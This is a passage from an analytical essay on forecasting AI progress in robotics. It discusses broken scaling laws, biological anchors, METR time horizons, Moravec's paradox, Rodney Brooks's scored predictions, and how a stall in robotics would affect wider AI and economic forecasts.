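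| At the break | 11% | 2.6% |
| 10 times | 43% | 41% |
| 100 times | 100% | 100% |

If a team's largest model used a tenth of the compute at the break, the team would have to measure the reducible error to about 1 percent to notice even the gradual bend. Loss on held-out text can be measured that precisely, but robot success rates can't, because 100 trials of a robot that succeeds half the time leave a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. More careful statistics wouldn't help predict the sharp break, because points where the bracket equals 1 fit every sufficiently large value of d equally well.

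The formula does have a good record at a somewhat easier but still useful task, which is predicting where a curve will go once it has started to turn. Caballero and colleagues compared it with four simpler formulas on the error of image classifiers as the pretraining data grew. It extrapolated best on 69 percent of the tasks, and the runner-up was best on 14 percent. On language tasks it was best 75 percent of the time. They also report accurate extrapolations for video generation and for robots, both in familiar conditions and out of distribution. In most of these tests, however, the points used for fitting lay around a break, so they did not test whether the formula can predict a turn that hasn't started.

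Fitting a scaling law with a break also takes more data than robot-arm studies usually have, because even a single break means estimating six constants. Lin and colleagues had six points per line, and Xiaomi had three usable amounts of pretraining data. *RoboJEPA* had enough models to fit such a law, but found that a simpler curved law predicted its largest models better.

A bend in a scaling curve is easier to predict when its cause is known, because researchers can produce it at small scale. Lin and colleagues did this when they found that robots stopped improving after about 50 demonstrations per place and object. A much larger project can use that figure to roughly estimate where its own curve will flatten, which it could not do by extrapolating from the steep part of the curve.

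### Biological anchors

Forecasts of AI in general have mostly not given physical work a curve of its own. The best-known early example is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), written for the funder Open Philanthropy. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the scale of the industrial revolution. Cotra started from estimates of how much computation a human brain does per second, and used them to guess how large a transformative model would have to be. The compute to train it was then roughly

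(compute per second of experience) × (seconds per example) × (number of examples).

The middle term is the task horizon, the average amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model improved it. The horizon is about a second for predicting the next word, but might be months or years for learning to run a company. Cotra didn't know which horizon was right, so she spread her probability over three ranges: 1 to 1,000 seconds, 1,000 to 1 million seconds, and 1 million to 1 billion seconds. Moving up one range multiplies the compute needed by about a thousand, which adds 4.7 years if compute grows 4.3-fold a year.

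This treats a long task as one that needs a lot of compute, which is reasonable for work on a computer. For a robot, it omits the real time each attempt takes, which faster chips don't shorten. Her main example of a transformative system was a program that does a professional's job remotely, so the omission did little harm to her own forecast. Anyone who applies her dates to household robots has to assume that simulation or human video will supply the experience.

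The horizon assumption can also be too pessimistic. Generalist's GEN-1 averaged 99 percent success on its tasks after about an hour of robot data for each. The tasks took minutes, but the model had evidently learned most of what it needed from pretraining on short-horizon predictions.

### Time horizons for code and for cars

A newer kind of forecast skips compute and extends a trend in what models can do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures this with a *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. It fits the following curve to the success rate p on tasks of length t, where h is the horizon:

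p = 1/(1 + e^(β·log₂(t/h)))

With β at its usual value of about 0.6, each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by 1.8.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated time horizons for nine existing benchmarks and Tesla's driving software. Horizons in software, mathematics and science questions ranged from 50 minutes to 200 or more and doubled every two to six months. Tesla's horizon, measured as time between failures, doubled about every 20 months.

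The software trend has since sped up. METR (2026) put the doubling time over 2019 to 2025 at 196 days. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) puts the current figure at about 3.6 months, again on mostly software tasks. Over five years, the horizon would grow about 100,000-fold with a 3.6-month doubling time and eightfold with a 20-month one.

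Requiring higher reliability widens the gap between software and driving. On METR's curve, a model with a one-hour horizon succeeds 99 percent of the time only on tasks of about 18 seconds. Reaching 99 percent on one-hour tasks takes nearly eight more doublings, which is 2.3 years at the software pace and almost 13 years at the driving pace. The driving figure is only illustrative, because METR did not estimate β for driving.

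The 20-month figure is limited evidence because it covers only Tesla, dates from mid-2025, and is being compared with benchmark results, which METR used for every other domain. Benchmark tasks are easy to run and score, which makes it easy to improve on them through reinforcement learning, and METR expects them to be easier than the real work they imitate. Some of the gap between coding and driving may therefore come from comparing benchmark performance with real-world performance. A fair comparison would use a real-world measure for coding too, such as the time between serious mistakes by a coding agent in a working company.

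Horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than in software, partly because models clicked in the wrong place, but they doubled about as fast. METR puts the lag at around two years, so a forecaster can add two years to the software date. Where horizons grow more slowly than in software, as with driving, the gap widens every year. The forecast for robot arms depends heavily on which pattern applies, and METR's comparison doesn't settle it. METR says it had almost no domains with short horizons, so it can't tell whether such domains catch up or stagnate.

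### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the classic reason to expect separate curves. In *Mind Children* (1988), he observed that computers could match adults at intelligence tests and draughts far more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He argued that animals have been evolving to perceive and move for hundreds of millions of years, so these skills are highly refined and feel effortless, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard mainly because people are bad at it.

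If Moravec is right, human working time is a poor measure of difficulty for physical tasks. A person catches a slipping glass in under a second, so the task would rank among the easiest on any chart of time horizons. METR saw a mild version of this problem with video, where the length of a clip hardly predicted whether a model could answer questions about it.

GPT-6 Astra's results fit the paradox. It was good at deciding which drawer to open and poor at turning a cylinder in its fingers. But this could also be because people have written down trillions of words and recorded very few finger movements. The two explanations lead to different forecasts. A skill that is intrinsically complex should keep needing large amounts of data and compute, while one that only lacks recordings should improve quickly once they exist. *EgoScale*'s gains from human video support the second explanation for arms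 and grasping. For fine finger control, the evidence is still too mixed to favour either.

Moravec's paradox concerns how well machines perform compared with people, so it implies nothing definite about scaling exponents. Vision was once one of Moravec's hard problems, but image models have scaling curves much like those for text.

### Remote work first, robots later

More recent timeline models usually separate cognitive and physical work. In his compute-centric model of AI takeoff (2023), Tom Davidson defines general AI by cognitive tasks alone. In *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, AI systems first automate programming, then AI research, and only afterwards design and direct large numbers of robots. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Rose Hadshar and Davidson, treats growth in factories and robots separately from growth in software.

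Such models assume that very capable software will solve robotics after it has automated research, so they don't require robot policies to scale like language models. Current scaling curves for robots can't confirm this assumption, because it implies that someone (or some system) will replace the methods behind those curves. But it is less speculative than it was a year ago, because a coding agent has already written the 5,000 training scenes for *RoMA*, and better software nearly doubled Astra's success on RoboDojo in a few weeks.

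### Brooks's dates

Among forecasters who expect slow progress, Rodney Brooks has the most useful record. He published dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has scored them every year since. Most have the form "no earlier than" a given year. In mid-2026 he reviewed the list again in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* and declared several correct ahead of time.

| Prediction | Brooks's date | His verdict in 2026 |
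|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Correct |
| A robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | Not before 2028 | Correct |
| Robots in service that carry a parcel from the vehicle into the house | Not before 2028 | Correct |
| A robot on sale, at a high price, that can get around almost any US home | Not before 2030 | Open, and perhaps too early |
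| Dexterous robot hands generally available | Between 2030 and 2040 | Open |
| A major city bans human drivers from a sizeable area | Between 2027 and 2031 | Not before 2027 is correct, by 2031 is doubtful |

Brooks (2026) concludes in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that his predictions were slightly too optimistic overall. That is a good record for someone many readers considered a pessimist in 2018, when car companies were promising driverless taxis within a few years.

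This way of keeping score is also lenient. A "no earlier than" prediction fails only if the event happens too early, so an event that never happens counts as a success. Brooks has done less well on predictions with a latest date, which are a harder test. He expected tourist flights to the edge of space to run more than once a week by 2026, but both companies in the business have paused their flights.

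Whether a forecast was right also depends on how its terms are defined. Brooks predicted that driverless taxis able to pick up and drop off passengers anywhere within some part of a major city would arrive no earlier than 2032, and he still lists that prediction as open. Waymo's cars already carry passengers around San Francisco without a driver. Brooks objects that remote staff advise the cars when they get confused, that gig workers go out to shut their doors, and that a car recently refused to take him to his house. Someone who counts any taxi with no one in the driver's seat as driverless could reasonably say his forecast was off by several years.

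Brooks bases his forecasts on how long technologies take to develop and spread, not on scaling curves. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he explains that a new research idea typically takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid lab demonstration. Software then takes another 20 years or so to spread, and hardware takes longer. In 1987 he first heard a talk about a car driving itself on a motorway, and in 2012 he first rode in a predecessor of Waymo's cars. When a reader suggested that AI might be shortening these cycles, he replied that people always believe their own time is different.

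This is hard to dispute as a base rate for deployment, but it is weaker as a forecast of ability. ChatGPT reached hundreds of millions of people in about three years, much less than 20, because they already owned the devices to run it on. There is no such stock of idle robots, so the hardware argument still holds, but a shortage of hardware limits the number of robots more than it limits what the best one can do. His boldest current prediction is about ability. He expects that the dexterity of robots in real use will still be "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036, a prediction that depends on his claims about touch as well as on historical averages.

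### Playground's projection

The best system now finishes one in ten of the hardest tasks on a benchmark with real robots. Playground projects that within a year the best system would finish about nine in ten, if the pace since September 2026 holds. At the slower pace of the past two years, it would finish about a quarter.

Raising the completion rate from 10% to 90% multiplies the odds of finishing a task by 81, and raising it from 10% to 25% multiplies them by three. The index would rise much more. If it doubled every five weeks for a year, the odds of beating an older policy would grow about 1,350-fold, and if it doubled every five months, they would grow about fivefold. Playground therefore assumes that the odds of finishing a task rise with the index, but more slowly. This assumption is sensible, but nobody has yet observed the relation over anything close to that range.

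The projected price of $12 a task assumes that computing costs stay the same. An attempt already costs about $12 and takes about three minutes, and under the projection nine in ten attempts would succeed. The projection also assumes that a model able to do the hard tasks will need no more calls or longer reasoning than today's models do when they fail. The *JustRUA* software, by contrast, improved Astra's results but made each attempt more expensive, because it kept every image.

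The projection's largest assumption is that model releases will keep bringing improvements at a steady pace. It does not include compute as a variable, so it extends the combined effect of bigger models, better training and new ideas. Two models released eight days apart produced most of the recent jump, though the improvement was broad. On five benchmarks that Playground has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best policy completes at least 80 percent of the time rose from 25 to 43 percent in three months, after rising from 17 to 25 percent over the previous year. If laboratories have only just begun to tune general models for robots, as Playground believes, a burst of easy gains is likely, and so is a slowdown afterward.

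Extrapolating trends has worked fairly well in software, where recent errors have been underestimates. In March 2025, extending a one-hour horizon at the seven-month doubling time would have given a forecast of about seven hours by November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues report up to 27 hours, on a new and harder set of tasks. Playground's index has no similar record of forecasts to check.

The slower pace seems the safer central guess for robots, with a substantial chance of much faster progress. The projection can be checked in November 2027, and a result near nine in ten would be strong evidence that robot control now follows the general models' curve. It would not refute Brooks's predictions for 2028, because a system could finish most of a benchmark's tasks with a gripper and still be years from lifting a frail person out of bed. Epoch AI's early 2026 review of what autonomous robots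 can do similarly found that they were in commercial use for simple jobs such as warehouse picking but not yet reliable enough for harder ones.

### Would a stall in robotics delay everything else?

Forecasts about AI research would hardly change, because writing code, running experiments on models and reading the results all happen on computers. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) as finding that capabilities at the company are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly. But if it is even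 roughly right, the acceleration has happened without robots.

A stall in robotics caused by a shortage of recordings, weak robot hands or poor simulation of contact would not be evidence about language models. It would be more worrying if general models stopped getting better at controlling robots while their training compute kept growing, because the same weakness in handling unfamiliar situations might later show up in other work.

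Forecasts about the whole economy are much more exposed. METR's 2025 comparison makes the general point that the date of full automation depends on the last skills to be automated. A simple formula shows how strongly those skills can hold back the rest. If a share s of the time a project takes is physical work that doesn't get faster, and AI does everything else k times as fast, the project as a whole speeds up by a factor of

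1/(s + (1 − s)/k).

If physical work takes 30 percent of the time needed to run a drug trial or build a power station, and thinking takes the rest, then making the thinking ten times as fast makes the whole project 2.7 times as fast. Even if the thinking took no time at all, the project would be only 3.3 times as fast.

Over longer periods, this limit also affects AI itself. Every date in the first table assumes growth in compute, which requires people to build chip factories, data centres and power lines. A stall in robotics wouldn't slow that construction below its present rate, so forecasters can ignore that possibility for the next few years. Some scenarios for the 2030s have compute growing faster than human builders can manage, which would require either capable robots or many more workers.

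The physical share isn't entirely fixed, either. Hadshar and Davidson point out that AI could direct human labour before it has robots of its own, for instance by talking an inexperienced electrician through a repair. That would reduce s without any progress on robot hands. It's unclear how far this could go, but a forecaster who expects general-purpose robots to arrive late shouldn't assume that AI's effects on physical work will come equally late.
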